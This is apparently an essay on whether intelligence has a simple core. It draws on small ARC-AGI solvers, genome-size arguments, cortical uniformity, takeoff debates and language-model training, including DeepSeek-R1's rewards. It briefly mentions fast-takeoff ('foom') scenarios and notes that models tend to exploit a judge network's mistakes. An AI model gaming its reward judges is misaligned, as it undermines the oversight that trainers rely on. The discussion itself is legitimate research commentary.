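Three very small systems have shown how far a program can get on these puzzles with almost no stored knowledge. The smallest is CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). It has 76,000 parameters, which start out random, and it trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It searches for the shortest description from which its network can reproduce the puzzle's grids. The network also generates the missing grid, and gets it right if the description has captured the rule. CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on an ordinary graphics card.

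This is Solomonoff's preference for short descriptions in a form that a home computer can run, and it is among the best practical evidence for the simple-core view. But Liao and Gu built knowledge of the puzzles into the network. For example, it treats colours as interchangeable and has layers that pass information along rows, columns and diagonals. These would count as priors in Chollet's formula. A network with the same number of parameters but without these features would probably do much worse.

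Wang and colleagues' *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) has 27 million parameters and a brain-inspired design with two connected modules, a slow one for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed computation. They trained it on about a thousand puzzles, along with rotated, reflected and recoloured copies, and reported a score of 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, found that the system scored 32 per cent on hidden puzzles, then removed parts of it one at a time to see which mattered. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only about five percentage points. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back to it for improvement, which the original paper had hardly emphasised. A single round of this refinement added 13 points. When the foundation trained the model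 only on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, it still scored 31 per cent on the public set, compared with 41 per cent with the usual training. So the model learned most of what it needed from the puzzles it had to solve, and transferred fairly little from one puzzle to another.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design further in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model has one network of two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the draft, and repeats. After training on a thousand examples, it solved 87 per cent of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55 per cent for the larger model. Accuracy fell to 79.5 per cent with four layers and to 82.4 per cent with two separate networks. It fell most, to 56.5 per cent, when she trained the network on only the last step of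 its recursion instead of the whole sequence.

These ablations are evidence for a simple procedure, since removing parts made the system better. But even at this tiny scale, no single design was best for every task. The best network for Sudoku had no attention, the mechanism that lets transformers relate distant parts of their input, and it failed completely on large mazes. A version with attention solved 85 per cent of the mazes but fewer of the Sudokus.

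Both recursive models also depend on an identifying label unique to each puzzle. During training, the model learns what to do when given that label. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that accuracy falls to zero if the label is blank or random. The model therefore works out the rule during training, by adjusting its parameters, rather than from the examples when it answers, so training is part of its inference procedure.

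| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not public | 98% | 77% |

CompressARC's 20 per cent comes from public puzzles and the other ARC-AGI-1 scores from hidden ones, so they aren't strictly comparable. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have the same form but combine several rules, or apply a rule differently depending on context. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reported in 2025 that ordinary language models scored zero on ARC-AGI-2 and o3 scored one or two per cent. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77 per cent, and the small systems were far behind.

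We can't conclude from this that knowledge explains the difference. Gemini has vastly more stored facts, but it also writes out long chains of reasoning, and developers may have trained it on many similar puzzles. Solving a puzzle about coloured shapes doesn't require facts about geography. It may well help to have seen thousands of ways one pattern can turn into another, but that kind of knowledge is hard to distinguish from a reasoning method.

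### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, so the test involves planning as well as inference. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs. People can solve all the games. In the foundation's revised figures, the best frontier model at the time of release scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July.

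On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that passes it each screen, carries out its actions and controls how much of the past it sees. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

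The network was the same, so the 37-point difference comes from the procedure around it, particularly from how the system keeps track of what it has already tried. A player who forgets which doors are locked will keep trying them, however much she knows about doors. This is direct evidence that changing the procedure can matter a great deal when stored knowledge stays fixed. We can't tell from it how simple the better procedure is, or how much it would help a weaker network.

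The gap also makes it harder to say what a score measures. The standard result is the right one for comparing models, and the other shows what one company's complete system can do, but neither measures the network alone. The foundation did not claim that Astra has general intelligence, which is reasonable given Chollet's definition. A high score shows skill at the test, but we can't say the skill was acquired efficiently without knowing how much related practice went into the system. Still, Chollet told Patel in 2024 that he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of them adapting to truly new tasks. Results like these are at least much closer to that than anything available then.

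### A core without the encyclopedia

If procedure and knowledge are separable, it should be possible to build a model that has the procedure without most of the knowledge. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed such a model in June 2025 and called it a "cognitive core". It would have a few billion parameters and trade encyclopedic knowledge for ability. It wouldn't store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it could recognise his name and look the date up.

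Karpathy later told Dwarkesh Patel that memory may even hold language models back, because they rely on what they remember instead of working things out. He guessed that a billion parameters might eventually be enough. When Patel asked why the model couldn't be far smaller, Karpathy said that a thinker needs some basic knowledge to think at all. Lenat and Feigenbaum similarly held that a system needs some knowledge even to state a problem properly.

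Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024) that language models can store up to about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold roughly 250 megabytes of facts, and one with a trillion could hold 250 gigabytes. Removing facts could save a lot of space, but the estimate comes from models trained on artificial biographies, and it doesn't measure how many parameters reasoning needs.

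Several experiments have tried to separate procedure from knowledge. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that look up facts in a database as they write. Training does not reward the models for predicting the looked-up facts, so it does little to make them memorise those facts. They did about as well as considerably larger models on standard tests. This supports half of Karpathy's proposal, that facts can be stored outside the model, but most of the tests measured factual knowledge or fluency rather than hard reasoning.

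*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) taught models procedure before facts. The models first trained on abstract data from simple algorithms, such as sequences of correctly matched brackets, which contain no information about the world. When this abstract data made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the total, the models needed only 55 per cent as much ordinary text, or 67 per cent as much computer code, to predict that material as well as models that skipped the first step. This suggests that some of what a network learns from text is a general ability to handle sequences, which it can learn more efficiently from abstract data.

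The most direct attempt to separate procedure from knowledge removes memories from a trained network. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the components of a network's parameters that matter to only a few inputs, as we would expect of a memorised passage, and kept those that matter a little to very many. After the edit, a model with 7 billion parameters recited 3.4 per cent of the passages it had memorised, down from nearly all of them. Its scores on tests of logical reasoning were between 95 and 106 per cent of the original scores. It could still answer questions about a text it was given, but it became worse at recalling facts unaided.

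Arithmetic performance also fell, to between 66 and 86 per cent of its earlier level, depending on the test. This network seems to have stored much of its arithmetic in the same narrow way as its facts, perhaps more like a multiplication table than a method, although most people would call arithmetic a very short procedure. A core stripped of memories might therefore need a calculator. Karpathy's proposal includes one, because he expected his small model to rely heavily on tools.

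## What brains, genes and evolution suggest

People can plan a journey, and some can do physics, with a brain that grows from a single fertilised egg. The genes in that egg can hold only so much information, which limits how long the instructions for building a human mind can be.

### Twenty-five million words

Nielsen's estimate, in the appendix that LibreTexts republished, starts from the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. DNA is a chain of chemical letters of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits of information. By Nielsen's figures, the two species differ at about 125 million of their roughly 3 billion letters, which makes 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain, so for the sake of argument he assumed half, or 125 million bits. English text carries about one bit per letter, because we can often guess the next letter from the ones before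 it, so 125 million bits would fill about 25 million English words, thirty times as many as the King James Bible.

If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections takes ten numbers to describe, as Nielsen allowed, a description of the finished brain would need about 70 quadrillion bits, half a billion times as many. So the genes can't specify each connection, and must contain something more like general rules for building a brain. With those genes, decent food and a stimulating environment, a healthy child grows up intelligent. Nielsen concluded that the genes in some sense contain the essence of how we think, and that a group of specialists could one day understand it.

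Nielsen's figures came from an incomplete chimpanzee genome. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) published nearly complete genomes for chimpanzees and five other apes in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*. When they compared pairs of genomes, between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of one had no simple one-to-one match in the other. The highest figures come from comparing humans with gorillas, so the figure for humans and chimpanzees is probably near the low end. Even 12.5 per cent of 3 billion letters is 375 million, three times Nielsen's number.

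Much of the unmatched DNA is repetitive, and repeats take little space to describe, so three times as many letters doesn't mean three times as much information. If a stretch of 10,000 letters occurs fifty times in a row, we can write it once, using 20,000 bits, and add the number of copies, instead of using a million bits. For a deletion of any size, we need only its position and length, which take at most 64 bits. Some of the mismatch also reflects how hard repetitive sequences are to align.

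Nielsen's method also leaves out the positions of the new letters. About 35 million of the differences are changes to single letters, scattered through the genome. Each takes about 8 bits to locate and 1.6 bits to specify which of the other three letters replaces the old one. That comes to about 330 million bits, more than his whole estimate.

Most of these changes probably make no difference to the brain. Natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of the human genome, and changes elsewhere mostly accumulate by chance. Comparing one person with one chimpanzee also picks up differences that only some people carry, which can't explain what all humans have in common. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* deals with this by adding more human genomes to the comparison.

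In 1995, Robert Worden argued for a much smaller number, calculating that human and chimpanzee brains can differ by at most 5 kilobytes of genetic design. Selection happens when some individuals leave more offspring than others, so it can add only a limited amount of information in each generation. David MacKay later showed that, in a simple model, sexual reproduction raises that limit enormously, so Worden's figure is uncertain.

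| What is described | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| All connections in a human brain (Nielsen) | 70,000,000,000,000,000 |
| The whole human genome | 6,000,000,000 |
| The human–chimpanzee difference (Nielsen) | 250,000,000 |
| The half he assigned to the brain | 125,000,000 |
| A program of 1,000 lines, 40 characters each | 320,000 |
| Worden's limit for the brain | 40,000 |

Whichever number is right, the difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes isn't a complete program for thinking. A software update of a few kilobytes can make a program much faster, but it does nothing without the program it changes. Chimpanzees can already see, remember, learn and solve problems, and we share most of the DNA behind those abilities. Nielsen admitted that the key to intelligence might lie in this shared DNA, though he guessed that it didn't.

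To be sure of including the whole program, we have to count the entire genome. *Lost in translation* puts this at about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, on the implausible assumption that every letter matters to the brain. That is roughly what a compact disc holds, and it is enough space for an enormous number of special-purpose mechanisms.

Genes also do nothing until a cell reads them. The egg supplies the machinery for this, and the growing embryo supplies chemical signals and physical forces. The length of the genome therefore depends on its interpreter, just as the length of a program does. The interpreter probably contains little extra information about thinking in particular, because most of the machinery is common to all animals and is itself a product of genes.

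Nielsen's step from limited information to something people can understand is weaker. Genes affect one another in long chains, and the same gene can act in the skin, the gut and the brain. The path from genes to thought could easily be what Marr called a Type 2 problem, in which many influences act at once and no shorter description exists. And 125 million bits is nearly 400 times the size of the thousand-line program that Nielsen didn't expect anyone to find. The genetic argument rules out evolution having specified the adult brain connection by connection, but it is compatible with both the simple-core and many-mechanisms views.

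### Growing a network from a small genome

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, a mismatch the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares humans with a tiny worm that has 302 neurons. A table of every possible connection between those neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million, so its genes could list them all. The human genome is only about thirty times as long, but listing the connections of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take at least 10^15 bits, between a hundred thousand and a million times what the genome can hold. A genome can make up the difference by encoding rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to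 specify the wiring of a grid of any size.

A grid like this can't recognise a fox or build a web, so Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether compact rules can also produce a network that does something useful from the start. They used a small neural network as an artificial genome. Every neuron in a larger network had a label of binary digits, loosely representing the molecules on a cell's surface. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting strengths, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated. They wanted a genome G with a low value of

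J = E(G) + γ × H(G)

where E(G) is the error of the large network before any further training, H(G) is the complexity of the genome, and γ determines how much complexity counts. In practice, they chose a size for the genome and then minimised the error.

| Task | Compression | Correct immediately | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
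| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent. In the first row, about 2,000 numbers generated a network with about 600,000 connections. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, performance dropped to chance, so it depended on how the strengths were arranged and not just on their range.

To the surprise of Shuvaev and colleagues, the compressed networks didn't learn faster than ordinary ones. They started with a higher score and then improved along the same curve. A genome that had adapted to digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. When the researchers moved from photographs to house numbers, early layers built by the genome helped, but the last layers hurt performance. So the genome mostly carried knowledge of one task, like an instinct, rather than a better method of learning. Evolution may have compressed a learning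 procedure in the same way, but these experiments don't show that it did.

Other researchers have extended the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome stores probability distributions for the connections instead of fixed strengths.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to recurrent networks, which can keep track of earlier inputs because they feed their activity back into themselves. The compressed networks performed as well as directly trained ones, and some of their connections were much more robust to noise. The paper suggests that a network's size and complexity may depend only partly on how difficult its task is. This supports the weak claim that a capable network can have a short description, though the tasks tested were far simpler than planning a journey.

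### How uniform is the cortex?

The human cortex is a sheet a few millimetres thick, and most of it has six layers with similar kinds of cell. In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of it carries out the same basic operation. In his view, one area handles vision and another touch because they have different connections. If he was right, many copies of one procedure could underlie seeing, speaking and planning.

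Recent studies of gene activity in single cells partly support him. In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared a visual area of the mouse cortex with a distant area involved in movement. Nearly all types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other neurons, occurred in both areas. But most types of excitatory neuron, which activate other neurons and carry signals over long distances, occurred in only one. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues examined eight areas of the human cortex and found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all of them, though the proportions varied considerably. The primary visual cortex differed most from the other areas and had some specialised neurons of its own.

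These areas look like variations on a common plan, as we would expect if evolution had adjusted one circuit for different uses. But we can't tell what cells compute from a list of their types. Areas with slightly different cells could follow the same learning rule, and different wiring could make areas with identical cells do different things.

In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group reported a more direct test. In newborn ferrets, they removed the normal input to the part of the brain that relays sound to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eye grew into that part instead, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. Its neurons came to respond most strongly to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and those that responded to similar angles were clustered together. The resulting map of angles resembled the one in a normal visual cortex but was less orderly.

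To test whether the ferrets could use these signals, the group rewired one side of each animal's brain and trained the animals to respond one way to sounds and another way to lights that the normal side could detect. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets responded as they would to a light, not a sound. They could also tell some striped patterns apart, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

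Nielsen called the result astonishing but thought it gave only limited support to the idea of common principles, because the tests measured only crude aspects of vision. The ferrets also didn't have to infer or plan anything. Sight and hearing both involve finding patterns in signals from an orderly sheet of receptors, so a learning rule that works for one may well work for the other. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that simple rules that strengthen connections with use can produce such maps without detailed genetic instructions.

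Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that neuroscientists have misread many classic cases of brain areas taking over new functions. They think these areas mostly use abilities they already had. That would make the cortex less flexible than enthusiasts claim, but not necessarily less uniform. If the auditory cortex could already process visual patterns before any rewiring, it and the visual cortex may have had similar circuits from the start.

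### Minsky's society

Marvin Minsky drew the opposite conclusion from the brain's anatomy. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large society of "agents", simple processes that differ greatly from one another. He wrote that intelligence comes from "our vast diversity" and not from a single perfect principle. In a 1994 reply to reviewers, he pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with significantly different architectures, many of them involved in different mental activities.

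Nielsen also cites evidence from evolutionary psychology. People in all cultures make music, dance, swear, and use verbs and pronouns. Particular brain areas control many kinds of behaviour, and these areas are in similar places in different people. This could mean that evolution built a separate mechanism for each behaviour. Nielsen argues that common principles could still explain the differences. That is possible, but it isn't a reason to think such principles exist.

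Learning can produce a specialised brain area in a predictable place, as it does with reading. People invented writing only about 5,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have built a brain area for it. Yet learning to read produces an area that responds strongly to written words, in roughly the same place in nearly everyone. Existing connections to areas for vision and language probably determine where it forms.

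Even recognising faces may depend more on learning than it appears to. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing any faces did not develop the clusters of face-selective neurons that other monkeys have, although they did develop clusters that respond to hands.

Other abilities need little learning. A spider can build a web soon after birth, and Shuvaev and colleagues also mention that rats fear the smell of foxes even if they have never met one. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of mice reacting to a looming shape and newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. A general procedure that learned everything from experience would be too slow here, because a turtle that had to find the sea by trial and error would probably be eaten before it got there.

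Minsky's case is also stronger outside the cortex. In 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cells and cell nuclei from across the human brain into over 3,000 groups by their gene activity. Neurons were especially diverse in the midbrain and hindbrain, evolutionarily old regions that help control breathing, movement and basic reactions. So the brain as a whole is not one repeated circuit, but much of this diversity may have little to do with inference or planning.

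### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain's algorithms for their relevance to AI safety, has a theory that fits both the uniform cortex and the more varied regions beneath it. He proposes that the cortex and several connected regions use a fairly simple, general procedure to learn from scratch during a person's life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many innate circuits that supply drives such as hunger, pain and interest in other people. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that researchers haven't yet discovered the learning procedure, and that it is far more powerful than anything behind current language models.

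Byrnes's main evidence is that people have invented farming, calculus and spaceflight in the past 50,000 years without anyone giving them examples to copy, although human brains have probably changed little in that time. He uses this to defend a scenario called "foom", in which a small team with modest computing power turns an unimpressive system into a superintelligent one within months or even days.

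One objection is that if a much more powerful approach to AI existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare for technologies with extreme profit potential, but he points to inventions that people could have made much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more wood where players tend to hit the ball. Otten's one-line improvement to leanCoP is similar. Still, these inventions were easy to make once someone had thought of them, whereas neuroscientists have been looking for the algorithm of the cortex for decades. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues for a slower takeoff than Byrnes expects.

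Human achievements show that the brain's procedure is powerful, but not that it is simple. Byrnes bases his case for simplicity on the limited size of the genome and the relative uniformity of the cortex, and neither is conclusive. His division between a simple learner and complicated drives may also be too neat. If innate circuits make a baby look at faces, listen to speech and copy adults, they determine what data the learner receives. Without this guidance, the learner might be much less capable, and some of the complexity that Byrnes assigns to drives would then be part of what explains human ability.

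### Six million years

Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, according to Yoo and colleagues. The roughly 250,000 generations since then are a short time for evolution to build many complicated mechanisms one after another. Yet humans can do things that no chimpanzee can, such as algebra and brain surgery. People who think intelligence has a simple core infer that a few small changes made most of the difference, and that similar changes could make AI systems improve just as abruptly.

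Salamon and colleagues predicted that if intelligence is intelligible, the human brain would have more of a structure that already existed, and some genetic evidence fits this. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Yoo and colleagues list several genes specific to humans that researchers associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex. One of them, NOTCH2NL, arose from copies of an older gene and seems to delay when stem cells turn into neurons, so that more neurons eventually form. But a larger brain may not fully explain human intelligence.

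Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects to the comparison with AI. In a passage that Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that evolution wasn't primarily selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or accumulating culture, so it wouldn't be surprising if simple changes made them much better at all three. Selection also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group gains a lot. But AI developers try to make their systems useful throughout development, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow more steadily.

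His objection is about how suddenly AI will improve, and it hardly weakens the simple-core view. If simple changes to a chimpanzee would produce something close to human abilities, then the difference between the two minds has a short description, though the abilities they share might still be very complicated.

Ngo found Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing". He saw only a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised early versions in 1969. Ngo also doubted that anyone would have predicted the huge benefits of cultural learning before seeing an example of it.

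He then considered why other species lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. He gave 45 per cent to the explanation that evolution doesn't select for these skills directly, 40 per cent to the explanation that they aren't very useful without near-human general and social abilities, and 15 per cent to the explanation that they are too complex for other species to acquire. He called these numbers very rough. Only the last explanation clearly implies that humans needed complicated new machinery.

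Culture could suddenly become useful once people copy skills accurately enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of 1 / (1 − p) people before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 people at 90 per cent, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore greatly increase how much a group retains, although some skills are harder to copy than others.

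A rival explanation of human success gives more weight to culture and less to individual brains. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes cultural evolution as a second evolutionary search, which runs across many brains at once and much faster than genetic evolution. Through it, humans discovered fire, symbolic communication and specialised trades. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies. Once humans could pass on much of what they knew, each generation could start from what the last had learned. AI training doesn't face this obstacle, so Pope thinks the human case is little evidence about whether AI will improve in sudden jumps.

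The psychologist Cecilia Heyes applies this to thinking itself. According to Sperber's summary in *Instinct or gadget*, she holds that humans share their cognitive instincts with other primates and are special because of "cognitive gadgets", ways of thinking that people learn from each other. Sperber objects that she says little about how the environment contributes to the development of instincts. If Heyes is right, some of the procedures people use for inference and planning are cultural inventions, like long division, and we shouldn't expect to find them in the genes.

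In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantities and cause and effect, the children and chimpanzees both got roughly two thirds right. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about three quarters right and the apes about a third. This suggests that humans start with a particular advantage in learning from others, though a broader advantage could appear later as the brain matures.

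Culture can't be the whole explanation. Since the 1930s, several researchers have raised young chimpanzees in human homes. The animals learned household skills, and some learned signs, but none came close to a child's command of language. Some change in the brain must have come first, even if its main effect was to make people much better at learning from each other.

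## Short training programs and the large networks they produce

People wrote the training program of a language model, so we can read it, which nobody can yet do with the learning procedure of the cortex. In its basic form, the program contains no instructions for inference or planning. It adjusts a network until the network predicts text well, and any inferring or planning the network does results from that training.

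### Predict, measure, adjust

The program first splits its training text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single letters. It then repeats four steps.

1. It feeds a stretch of text into the network, which calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
2. It looks up the token that really came next and calculates the error, L = −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token.
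3. It works backward through the network's calculation to find how the error would change if each parameter were slightly larger. This step is called backpropagation.
4. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

θ ← θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, ∂L/∂θ is the slope from step 3, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change. Suppose the network is given the letters "emm" and assigns a probability of 20 per cent to the correct next letter, "a". The error is 1.61. If the slope for some parameter is 0.2 and η is 0.01, the program lowers that parameter by 0.002. It adjusts all the other parameters by the same rule and moves on to the next example. To write new text, a program runs the trained network, picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

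Good predictions can require inference. In the sentence "The last train left at 23:10 and the clock showed 23:25, so she had missed it", a network will predict "missed" more reliably if it compares the two times.

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, released in February 2026, trains a small transformer and generates text with it in 200 lines of Python. The file contains the code for loading and splitting the text, backpropagation, the transformer, the training and generation loops, and Adam, a standard method for choosing the size of each change to the network's weights. Karpathy describes this as the full algorithmic content and says that "everything else is just efficiency". Julio notes in *Demystifying AI* that the program imports only three of Python's standard modules, so it doesn't rely on a machine-learning library. Karpathy's earlier nanoGPT can train medium-sized models, but it is about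 600 lines long (Willison 2023) and relies on a large library.

According to The Daily Compress's summary, *microgpt* (2026), the program trains a network of 4,192 parameters on a list of 32,000 names. The 27 tokens are the 26 letters and a marker for the beginning and end of a name. The error starts at about 3.3, the value for random guessing, and falls to about 2.37 after 1,000 names. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rises from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11.

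Training a large model takes far more computation. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters, and Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*, reports that it trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^24 in total. If plain Python performed ten million of these a second, the job would take 20 billion years. So "just efficiency" includes everything needed to make a procedure that works in principle usable in practice. But much of the extra code only spreads the same calculation over thousands of processors, which adds no new principle of learning.

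### Counting the lines

Nielsen doubted that anyone would find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence. At 40 characters a line, his limit is 40 kilobytes. Whether language models have proved him wrong depends on what we count as the program.

| What we count | Approximate size | Compared with 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's program | 8 kilobytes | One fifth |
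| Llama 3's parameters, at two bytes each | 140 gigabytes | 3.5 million times |
| Llama 3's training text, at four bytes a token | 60 terabytes | 1.5 billion times |

One could reasonably count only the code. In the appendix to his textbook, Nielsen measured the complexity of the human brain by its genes and treated a stimulating childhood as a condition for intelligence, not as part of its description. By the same rule, the training text would be the model's upbringing. But a child needs far less language, and the code alone is not intelligent, since if it is given a list of names, it learns to make up names. To send a capable system to a place without the internet, one would have to send either the text or the finished parameters, and both are far over the limit.

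The basic learning algorithm therefore fits within a thousand lines, but a working system needs more. Real training programs also have stages that Karpathy's lacks, such as filtering the data and training the network further after it has learned to predict text. Nielsen required a system to match human thinking, and people still dispute whether current models do.

### The bitter lesson

Researchers could have tried to write the contents of the network by hand, as the Cyc project did with common sense. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that this approach always loses eventually. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. His argument has four premises:

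1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. Building human knowledge of a problem into a system helps in the short term.
3. In the long term, the gains from this level off, and the added complications make it harder to benefit from more computation.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

He concluded that general methods work best in the long run, and that researchers should build in only methods that can discover things, not what people have already discovered. His evidence came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, for example, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

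Sutton's position combines parts of both views of intelligence. He thought the contents of minds were "irredeemably complex", and listed ideas about space, objects and symmetry among the things researchers should stop trying to simplify. The methods that find these contents could still be few and general. But he argues for general methods more than simple ones, and a general method could be long. He also chose examples in which general methods had already won.

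Nielsen replied that even Sutton's first example mixed search with expert knowledge. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many from chess experts. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open line when a friendly pawn blocked the line but could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers said this feature was critically important in the second game of the match. AlphaZero later used no such features, but Nielsen guessed that its approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers. He argued that if general methods win only "ultimately", a researcher can't tell whether to use them for the next five years or wait for fifty.

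In *Machine Learning Explained*, Rodney Brooks describes a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes around 1960 to learn noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose a move. After a loss, he threw away the beads he had drawn, and after a win he put each one back with three more of the same colour. This learning rule is extremely short, but the machine needed 2,201 boxes. Michie reduced the number to 304 by treating rotated and reflected positions as the same, so the machine no longer had to learn that they were equivalent. Brooks thinks people typically structure problems for machine learning in this way.

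With enough data and computation, learners can often do without this help. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board, yet it became slightly stronger. In 2020, Google researchers tested a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images. It performed worse than more specialised networks when both trained on about a million pictures, but better when both trained on 300 million. In some physics problems, however, learning is close to hopeless unless someone builds in the symmetries, according to researchers whom Nielsen quotes. Sutton's third premise therefore seems to depend on how much data and computation are available, and a shortage of these can last longer than a research career.

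In language models, much of the human knowledge is in the training data rather than the code. People decide which text to keep, which problems to set and which answers to reward. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes an industry that builds environments where language models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel thinks this work would be pointless if the models were close to learning as people do. Building these environments looks a lot like the approach Sutton warned against, though the models still learn each skill by a general method.

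Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clear case of his bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said they learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He didn't count predicting the next token as a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. He accepted that language models use enormous computation, but noted that they also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

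### Rewarding correct answers

By then, developers were already adding reinforcement learning, a kind of learning from consequences. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network of 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to turn this network into a reasoning model called R1-Zero.

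The training used problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. A short instruction told the model to write out its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and each response earned

reward = accuracy + format

Accuracy depends on whether the final answer is right, or whether the code passes its tests. Format depends on whether the reasoning and the answer are in the right places. The training program then compares each response with the others in its group:

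A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the reward for response i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If A_i is positive, the program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in that response more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. Further terms keep each change small.

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer. Each correct one scores 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the program learns nothing from the problem.

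DeepSeek left out several training methods that developers had commonly used. At this stage, it gave the model no worked solutions to imitate and no reward for following a particular line of reasoning. It also didn't use a second neural network to judge the responses, because models tend to find and exploit such a judge's mistakes.

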